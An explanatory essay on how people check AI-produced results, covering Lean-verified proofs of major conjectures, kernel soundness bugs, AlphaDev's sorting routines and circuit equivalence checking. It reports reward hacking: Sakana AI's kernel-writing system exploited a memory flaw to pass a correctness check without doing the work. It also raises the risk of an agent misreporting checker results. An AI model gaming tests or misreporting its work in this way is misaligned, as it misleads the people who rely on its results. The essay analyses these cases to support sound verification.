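The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points, among n points in a plane, that can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős thought that a suitably scaled square grid was essentially the best arrangement, and for about 80 years most mathematicians agreed. In mid-May OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found an infinite family of better arrangements. The number of unit distances in these arrangements grows at least as fast as n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε above zero, whereas Erdős had expected the maximum to grow more slowly than any such power.

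OpenAI had shown the proof to outside mathematicians before the announcement, and nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. It gives a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument. The proof takes about four pages, and the nine credit its crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier work by three groups of mathematicians. In the rest of the paper, each author reflects individually.

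This was ordinary refereeing, except that OpenAI asked for the paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, whereas a journal editor would normally choose the referees. That matters less than it might because the rewritten proof is public and short enough for other specialists to read. One of the nine, Will Sawin, probably understood the argument well, since he also strengthened it, showing that ε can be more than 0.014, according to a column for the Mathematical Association of America.

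Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the companion paper, thinks AI systems have an advantage on problems like this because they can explore unpromising approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. Few people had looked for a counterexample, and the construction was long and tedious, with no early sign that it would work.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take a point, such as (x, y, z), to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, nearby points go to different places, so one can undo the map locally. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original map everywhere.

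On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the company's AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Its three coordinates are:

- F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If two different points go to the same place, no map can undo F. Take the point (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the coordinates come to:

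- F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (0, 0, −1/4) also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0), because F₁ equals z when x and y are zero. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) maps there too.

It remains to show that the determinant is constant. On the plane x = 0 this takes one line, because the table of derivatives there is:

| | by x | by y | by z |
|---|---|---|---|
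| F₁ | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| F₂ | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| F₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros leave only one product, so the determinant is −2 for all y and z. Away from that plane the algebra is longer but still routine, and the determinant is again −2.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao worked out how unlikely such a counterexample looks. The determinant could have had 1,299 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish, and a polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A blind search would therefore have been very unlikely to find the map. Like Cole's factors, though, the map is a certificate, so a reader can check it without knowing how anyone found it.

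Others posted Lean verifications of the counterexample on the day of the announcement. By the next day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had verified the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean

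The zeros of the Riemann zeta function control how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, and also covered a generalised version of the conjecture for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

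*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he says that he steered the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem they had already solved, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The announcement's timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the full proof on 16 November.

Alpöge published no paper. He said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting something so unreadable would be inappropriate. Many news reports repeated the figure, but three days later he admitted that it was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real write-up at about 60,000 pages, still far more than referees could read. The Kepler proof, which twelve referees gave up on checking, was about 300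 pages long.

Outsiders started compiling the code within hours. That evening, Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every file had compiled without errors and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also exported the proof as a 62-gigabyte file of raw steps that other checkers can read without running Alpöge's code. One of these checkers, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in a different programming language, accepted the proof after about 28 minutes. The next day, Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reported matching results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

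On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They certified that the hypothesis was stated correctly and that its proof was correct, and expressed "full confidence" in the result.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped test a proof it had helped write. An agent could misreport a checker's results. But the two mathematicians published logs and scripts, and by the time of the joint statement dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, so they would have discovered a false report from one agent.

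A rival manuscript without such checks fared differently. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people, with help from AI models, had reported problems in it.

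Alpöge had correctly guessed that most of the code was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original's length. A version laid out for easier reading has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's team confirmed the short version the next day. It is short enough that a person could conceivably read it, whereas Tao had placed the original at the far end of a range from readable proofs to proofs that exist only in Lean.

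### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the Riemann release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions for judging a claim that a computer has checked a proof. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, he warned that people need to ask them especially when an AI wrote the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities organised their statement around the four questions.

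| Question | What answers it | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | People who know both Lean and the subject | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Lean, on a large enough computer | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove the stated theorem? | The programs `comparator` and `con-leche --compare` | Both matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
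| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several independent proof checkers, which `lake comparator --paranoid` runs together | Lean's kernel and the other checkers accepted the exported proof |

Software cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. In a few symbols, Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can check this definition quickly, given that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which explains the n + 1. Lean's functions also have a value everywhere, so the definition must exclude s = 1, where the usual zeta function is undefined.

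It is easy to forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake. An error that made the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

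Some formal statements are too long to read with confidence. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is fair evidence against mistakes that would have made the theorem false, but not against mistakes that made it weaker.

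### OpenAI's October release

In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, too many for a group of nine experts to rewrite. Buzzard counts 722 papers, about 45 per cent of which came with some Lean code, and 290 theorems with Lean code. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine report that gives 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. The two totals are compatible if one result can have several papers, but neither source explains the difference.

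For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13 per cent, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the accompanying Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of that paper, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers, not that it covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished some of the formalisations. A reader who saw a Lean file attached to a paper could still easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

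OpenAI has also retracted three of the papers in the release because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining code to fail his tests, but when he wrote, nobody had run those tests on it systematically.

### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

Compiling a formal proof can take more memory than an outsider's computer has. In September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had written in 11 days. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, compares this with the 20 work-years people spent on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat code, and his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine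 with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a Lean file can contain programs as well as proofs, and an AI-written program could in theory delete the user's files. The exported form of the Riemann proof avoids this danger because it contains only proof steps to check.

Code can compile and prove something other than what its last line appears to state. Suppose a file deep in a library defined its own "zeta function" that always equals 1. The claim that all its nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2 would then be true simply because the function has no zeros. There were 175,187 files, too many for anyone to rule out such a trick by reading them.

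In June 2026, the Lean project launched `comparator`, which can detect this. Users write a short challenge file that imports only trusted material, here Mathlib, and states the theorem with the proof left blank. The program then tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement, including every definition it depends on. It also checks which axioms the proof uses, because an author could otherwise assume the hard part as an axiom. Sutherland separately confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered the library the challenge relied on.

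### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A bug in the kernel can defeat all the other checks, because a false theorem may still be stated correctly. This happened with the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted.

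Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the two checkers had unrelated bugs. Lean's users can define new types of data, including types nested inside other types. To handle a nested type, the kernel built an auxiliary version of it. A parameter that played no part in the data disappeared from this version, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression there and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Nanoda did check the parameter, but the older copy of Nanoda failed to verify a name in one kind of expression. The Collatz proof put an expression of that kind in the parameter that Lean's kernel did not check.

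Three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, which had been fixed a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Ordinary users were unlikely to run into Lean's bug by accident, because the software they normally use catches the invalid expression before it reaches the kernel. An AI system that keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer is more likely to find such a gap, even without intending to deceive.

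Lean can store each proof as a complete object so that other programs can recheck it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who wrote the original version of Isabelle, said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared these stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down. He would rather have smaller kernels. Lean's kernel handles complicated kinds of data definition, and the July bug was in that part. Isabelle and HOL Light construct such definitions from simpler principles outside the kernel, so a mistake there cannot produce a false theorem.

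In the postmortem, de Moura was more optimistic. He argued that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided users keep both programs up to date, because the false proof got through only as a result of two different bugs in two programs. His stronger evidence came from a search after the Collatz report, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them.

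This weakens Paulson's case but does not refute it. Selsam's bugs came from a deliberate search, so they are not the example Paulson asked for, of a checker exposing a false proof that someone had put forward. They do show that nanoda fails in different places from Lean's kernel, so it can catch errors the kernel misses. A second checker offers less protection if it copies the kernel's design. Another checker, lean4lean, also had the July bug because its author had carried over that part of the design.

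### Verified kernels and the logic behind them

Even a kernel with no programming mistakes would accept false theorems if the logic behind Lean contradicted itself. Hales addresses this worry for mathematicians used to set theory, the usual foundation of their subject. Lean instead uses a form of type theory, which rules out paradoxical objects as errors of grammar. In 1997 Benjamin Werner translated standard set theory into this kind of type theory. He also translated a version of the type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version of the type theory would therefore produce one in the enlarged set theory, and most mathematicians would be astonished by such a contradiction.

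Hales finds some reassurance in this, which is reasonable as far as the logic goes. But Werner's result is about a system on paper, and the July bug was in the program meant to implement it.

In October Lean's developers addressed that gap with con-leche, a kernel that comes with a formal proof of its reliability (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, some world of sets exists in which they are all true. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless the set theory used in the proof is inconsistent. It checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

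Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its reliability under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The official kernel must still be trusted, because a bug in it could have let a faulty proof through. To guard against possible errors in con-leche's compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The two programs depend on different compilers, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

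The Riemann proof tested these tools within weeks. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean returned no verdict on it because they did not support one kind of definition it used. A newer version of con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes. Returning no verdict was the safe response, but it shows that a verified checker can be sound but unable to handle the proof people need it for. De Moura also says the current way of running outside checkers will not work for much larger projects, and one Lean library already exceeds 50 million lines.

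### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled another famous problem, this one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model proved that a suitable outside force can make the equations "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof together.

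The announcement set off a dispute over credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up a method after learning that he and Alpöge were using it on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. Lean could not settle the dispute, because its kernel checks whether a proof is valid, not whose idea it was. Lance Fortnow observed in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that researchers had nevertheless started using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow.

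When a theorem has both a written proof and a Lean proof, the computer may not have checked the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof that used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was false.

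They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because its proof sums terms that shrink like the inverse fourth power of the frequency, where the paper uses the inverse cube. Elsewhere, the paper bounds an effect of pressure in terms of a single quantity. The Lean proof uses a different method, and its bound also depends on how steeply the velocity changes, which makes the two results hard to compare.

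Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves it, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the paper still needs ordinary refereeing, because an AI that revises its Lean code until the checker accepts it has no incentive to follow the text, and a strong incentive to depart from it where the text contains an error. This matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper. Someone who needs the m + 4 estimate, for example, cannot rely on Lean for it.

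Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This rules out a program that works for every text, but people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code, as they did, though they found the work delicate and slow.

The Riemann release avoided this problem because it had no paper to compare with the Lean proof, but the problem will return as people write one. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate claims and proves none of them outright. Lean has already confirmed the theorem, but someone will have to check separately that the guide explains the same proof.

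## Programs and circuits tested against a specification

When a computer can try every case, scientists do not need a proof assistant. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, an AI system that searches for fast programs, found routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Larger sorting programs call such routines repeatedly on small pieces of a long list. The specification for the short routines requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the numbers that went in. Without the second requirement, a program that always wrote three zeros would pass.

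### How AlphaDev searched

AlphaDev wrote its programs in assembly language, where each instruction does one small thing, such as comparing two values or copying a value between registers (storage slots inside the processor). Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, framed the search as a single-player game. At each turn, AlphaDev received the program so far and the contents of memory and the registers after the program ran on a set of inputs, then added one instruction. It was rewarded for correctness, measured by comparing the program's outputs with the right answers, and for speed. A neural network suggested promising instructions and a tree search explored where they led, much as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program.

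To reward speed, the team used either the measured running time or the number of instructions, which is much quicker to compute. Length is a good proxy for running time when a program runs the same instructions whatever the data. In such programs for three to seven items, the correlation between the two was at least 0.98. Length was a poor proxy for programs that branch, meaning they choose between instructions depending on the data. In branching programs for up to five items, the correlation was −0.68, so the longer ones tended to be faster. The team therefore rewarded measured time for branching programs. On one competitive programming problem, AlphaDev's program was faster than the human one even though it had 29 instructions rather than 13.

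AlphaDev's branchless program for sorting three items has 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human one. Its program for five items has 42 instructions instead of 46, and its program for four items matches the best human one at 28.

### The instruction AlphaDev dropped

The human programs were sorting networks, which compare the values at fixed pairs of positions in a fixed sequence and swap any pair that is out of order. Each compare-and-swap takes four instructions, and sorting three items requires three compare-and-swaps, or 12 instructions. Loading the numbers takes three more instructions and storing them takes another three, for a total of 18.

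Call the items A, B and C. The first compare-and-swap orders B and C, so B ≤ C from then on. Kutenin (2022), in *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, lists the instructions for the other two. With T as a spare register, and with conditions that also handle equal values, they are:

1. Copy C into T.
2. Compare A with C.
3. If A was larger, copy A into C.
4. If not, copy A into T.
5. Copy T into A. (AlphaDev dropped this.)
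6. Compare B with T.
7. If B was at most T, copy B into A.
8. If B was at most T, copy T into B.

After step 4, T holds the smaller of A and C. In the full version, step 5 puts that value into A, and after step 7 A holds min(A, B, C). Because B is at most C, min(A, B, C) equals min(A, B).

The shorter version computes min(A, B) directly. If B ≤ A, then B ≤ T also holds, and step 7 copies B into A. If B > A, then T equals A, so B > T and A keeps its original value.

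Three numbers can come in six orders if they all differ, and in seven more patterns if some are equal. The first compare-and-swap merges some of these, which leaves eight cases to check:

| Input | A, B, C once B ≤ C | min(A, B) | max(min(A, C), B) | max(A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,2,3 or 1,3,2 | 1,2,3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2,1,3 or 2,3,1 | 2,1,3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3,1,2 or 3,2,1 | 3,1,2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
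| 1,1,2 or 1,2,1 | 1,1,2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2,1,1 | 2,1,1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,2,2 | 1,2,2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,1,2 or 2,2,1 | 2,1,2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,1,1 | 1,1,1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ties matter because they can expose mistakes that don't show up when all the numbers are different. If a programmer wrote "less than" instead of "at most" in steps 7 and 8, the shorter version would still sort all six orders of different numbers, but it would turn 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. The full version would still work with the same mistake, because step 5 would already have put a 1 into A.

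### Why a few inputs can stand for all of them

Three 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶ possible combinations of values, far too many to test. But AlphaDev's sorting routines only copy and compare numbers, so they handle 5, 9, 7 exactly as they handle 1, 3, 2. Testing the 13 possible orderings of three numbers, including ties, therefore covers every input. Four numbers have 75 orderings and five have 541, few enough for AlphaDev to test them all as it searched.

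The count grows quickly, to 545,835 patterns for eight items. The zero-one principle states that a sorting network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every sequence of numbers, which cuts the count to 256. The documentation of the sorting library djbsort explains why the principle holds. Suppose a network wrongly puts 27 before 18. If every number that is at least 27 is replaced with 1 and every smaller number with 0, the network moves the new values in the same way, because a compare-and-swap only takes a minimum and a maximum. It therefore puts a 1 before a 0. So a network that fails on any sequence of numbers also fails on some sequence of 0s and 1s.

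The principle does not hold for assembly programs in general. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. The trouble comes from conditional copies, which can move a value that had no part in the preceding comparison. They prove that the principle holds again if, whenever the result of a comparison would trigger a conditional copy, both the value copied and the value it replaces lie between the two values compared. (The exact condition also covers how each kind of copy treats ties.)

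Checking that condition on every input would defeat the purpose, so the researchers use a stricter one that can be checked with only 0s and 1s. It requires that whenever the two compared values are equal, both values in the next conditional copy must equal them too. The researchers admit that this may rule out some of the best programs. AlphaDev still saved three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

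### Review by the LLVM developers

DeepMind's engineers translated the routines from assembly into C++ to add them to the C++ library of LLVM, a widely used collection of compilers and programming libraries. Their tests of the assembly therefore did not cover the code that users would run. For five items, they translated a 43-instruction program because it produced more efficient C++ than the 42-instruction one.

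The LLVM developers discussed the patch in public for more than two months. In January, Arthur O'Dwyer (2022) wrote in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* that he had only glanced at the code and cared little about speed on four items or fewer if larger arrays got faster. Nikolas Klauser (2022) approved the patch in February, although he saw no way to force the compiler to use the conditional copies that made the routines fast.

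A week later, O'Dwyer noticed that the patch made unnecessary copies of the comparator, the function callers can supply to decide which of two items comes first. The library had a test meant to catch this, and he asked why it had not failed. He guessed that the test data never reached the faulty code. O'Dwyer then suggested putting the patch on hold, partly because the developers were about to write a new sorting interface.

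Marco Gelmi (2022), who had submitted the patch, responded at the end of March by limiting the new routines to simple comparators and adding tests. Louis Dionne (2022) approved this version on 6 April and called it a "no-brainer" now that it was more conservative. He particularly liked the new tests, which check that the output is sorted and contains the original items.

The reviewers mostly commented on how the code would behave inside the library. This was sensible, because a computer can check every case of a three-item sort but not whether the change suits millions of existing programs.

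Kutenin had run into this problem at Google, where he worked on replacing the library's main sorting algorithm. C++ does not guarantee any particular order for items that compare as equal, but many programs had come to depend on the order the old algorithm produced, so even a correct replacement broke their tests. His team shuffled the data before each sort to expose this dependence, and the project uncovered several hundred bugs in programs that used the library. AlphaDev's routines mostly avoid the problem because they sort plain numbers, and equal numbers are interchangeable.

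The routines have stayed in the library, though developers have reorganised the code around them. According to LLVM's change log, developers simplified that code in August 2024, then undid the change in September because it seemed to slow down sorting. They restored it in October because it sped up sorting for large inputs, even though it slowed it down for small ones. The branchless routine for sorting three items was still in the library in January 2025.

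### Gains that depend on the machine

A correct sorting routine works on any processor that follows the rules of its instruction set, but its speed can vary between processors. Mankowitz and colleagues compared the speed of the new C++ code with that of LLVM's old routines on three processors. The table gives the change in running time, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Processor and data | Five items | 262,144 items |
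|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | −70.9% | −1.0% |
| ARMv8, 32-bit integers | −61.0% | −1.7% |
| AMD Zen 2, 32-bit integers | −69.7% | no significant change |
| Intel Skylake, decimal (floating-point) numbers | −71.1% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8, decimal (floating-point) numbers | −59.2% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2, decimal (floating-point) numbers | −78.6% | −0.8% |

Kutenin attributes most of the large gains on five items to removing the branches in LLVM's old routines, rather than to dropping instructions. Processors lose time when they guess a branch wrongly, and an ordinary sorting network also avoids branches. The instruction that AlphaDev removed from the three-item routine takes so little time on a modern processor that he would not expect its removal to show up in a benchmark. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the removed branches and the dropped instructions.

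Google DeepMind (2023) announced that AlphaDev had surpassed algorithms "honed by scientists and engineers over decades". This is true of the instruction counts for sorting three and five items, but it makes a narrow result sound broad. In the team's own experiments, a search that makes random edits matched AlphaDev on three, four and five items, with less computing, when it started from a good sorting network. It could not find the best programs from scratch.

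Ullrich and Hack soon did better in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, using a more systematic search that ran about a hundred times faster on an ordinary notebook computer. The search could list every correct program for sorting three items, so they could time them all and pick the fastest.

DeepMind had shown by brute force, over roughly 10³² programs, that sorting three items takes at least 17 of the instructions AlphaDev was allowed to use. *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), from the company mimicry, allows a wider choice of instructions and reports a 14-instruction program for non-negative numbers. By mimicry's own measurements, this ran 17 to 29 per cent faster than AlphaDev's. Another of its programs had only nine instructions and was faster on three of the four processors tested, but 9 per cent slower on the fourth.

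### Proof for longer sorting programs

A list of a thousand numbers has too many patterns to test, since even the zero-one principle would leave 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. The djbsort tools avoid this problem by working out how a program merges short sorted lists into longer ones. Each merging step needs far fewer tests, and checking every step establishes that the whole program sorts. On a large server, the tools checked four versions of the library at every length up to 1,024 in 71 minutes. They examine the compiled machine code, so users need not trust the compiler, though they must still trust the tools that interpret the code.

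People can write a proof for programs with a more complicated structure. In-place super scalar sample sort is a fast published algorithm that splits a list into as many as 256 groups at a time. Its designers worked with verification specialists to prove a Java version correct using KeY, a program prover. The specification is eight lines long and the program about 900. The team needed another 2,500 lines of annotations to guide the prover, and about four months of one person's work.

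The attempt exposed a bug that testing had missed. The original version could run for ever on a list that repeated one value many times. The team fixed the bug and then proved that the program always stops with the right numbers in the right order, assuming the computer does not run out of memory. The verified program was still 1.3 to 1.8 times faster than Java's standard sort on large inputs.

### Asking a solver for a difference

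Random tests are poor at finding rare mistakes. The djbsort tools simplify machine code with rewrite rules, and their documentation gives an example of a bad rule that assumes a 128-bit value never equals one particular number. A random test would almost never try that number, but a solver finds it quickly.

Chip designers use the same approach, called equivalence checking, when they change a circuit. They feed the same inputs to the old and new circuits and add a part that outputs 1 whenever the results differ. Then they use a solver, like the SAT solvers used to settle the Pythagorean triples problem, to search for an input that produces a 1. If none exists, the two circuits always give the same output.

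If an old circuit computes "(a and b) or (a and c)", a designer could save a gate by replacing it with "a and (b or c)", and the solver would find no difference. If the designer mistakenly wrote "a and (exactly one of b and c)", the solver would return a = b = c = 1, an input for which the old circuit gives 1 and the new one gives 0. These circuits have only eight possible inputs, which can be checked by hand, but a circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸. Solvers can often rule out huge groups of inputs at once, though large multipliers remain hard for them. The method also uses the old circuit as its specification, so any mistake in that circuit carries over to the new one.

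In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests score them. One proposal rewrote the description of what an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips does, removing unnecessary bits. The chip's designers confirmed that the new version was still correct. Google's standard design software had independently found the same saving, so this is better evidence that AlphaEvolve can make a safe change than that it can make one people could not have devised.

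### Checking 48 multiplications by algebra

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 49 for the 4 × 4 case.

Anyone can check such a method by multiplying out the brackets. For example, Strassen gets the top right entry of the answer by adding two of his seven products:

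a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel and leave the correct entry. AlphaEvolve's method has 16 entries, each with 256 possible products of an a and a b. In each entry, four of these products must appear once and the other 252 must cancel, so there are 4,096 coefficients to check. A computer can check them exactly in moments, and the result then holds for all matrices of ordinary or complex numbers.

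The figure of 48 multiplications means little without the rest of the specification. Shmuel Winograd had already reached 48 in the 1960s, and Abraham Waksman got down to 46 in 1970, but both relied on ab being equal to ba, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. AlphaEvolve's method does not rely on this, so programmers can split a large matrix into 16 blocks, apply the method to the blocks, and repeat the process inside each block. This may not save time, because the method needs many extra additions.

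### Sakana AI's fast code that skipped the work

A search that relies on a test can produce solutions that exploit the test's weaknesses. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics processors. The company claimed the system's kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Within about a day, outsiders who ran the code found that one of the most impressive kernels was about three times slower than the standard version.

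Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The evaluation computed the right answer, then released the memory that held it. A kernel could be given that same memory for its own output and leave it unchanged. The checker then found the right answer there, and the kernel looked extremely fast because it had done little or none of the work. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. AI agents working on alignment have done it too.

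This was less likely with AlphaDev's tests, since they covered every pattern of a tiny input. Nobody can test every input to a kernel that processes millions of decimal numbers. Rounding also makes the results of correct kernels differ slightly, so the checker has to accept answers that are close to the expected one.

Sakana AI repaired its evaluation and withdrew its original claims. Later in 2025 its researchers released a tougher benchmark, robust-kbench, which runs each kernel on varied inputs and settings, and they added language models that look for errors in the code before it runs. These tests still only sample a kernel's possible inputs. A simple way to prevent the memory trick is to fill the output area with junk before each run, so that a kernel that does nothing returns junk.

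## Antennas, chips and detectors tested by measurement

Unlike a matrix formula, which can be checked with algebra, an antenna has to be built and measured, because the finished object may differ from the computer design. On 22 March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), three satellites of about 25 kilograms each. Each carried an antenna that a computer had designed by evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly makes random changes to a set of designs and keeps the best. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who ran the search, describe the antennas as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Each antenna was a single wire with several odd bends. The team's leader, Jason Lohn, told NASA that "no human would build an antenna as crazy as this", referring to an earlier version with four arms.

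### What the mission required

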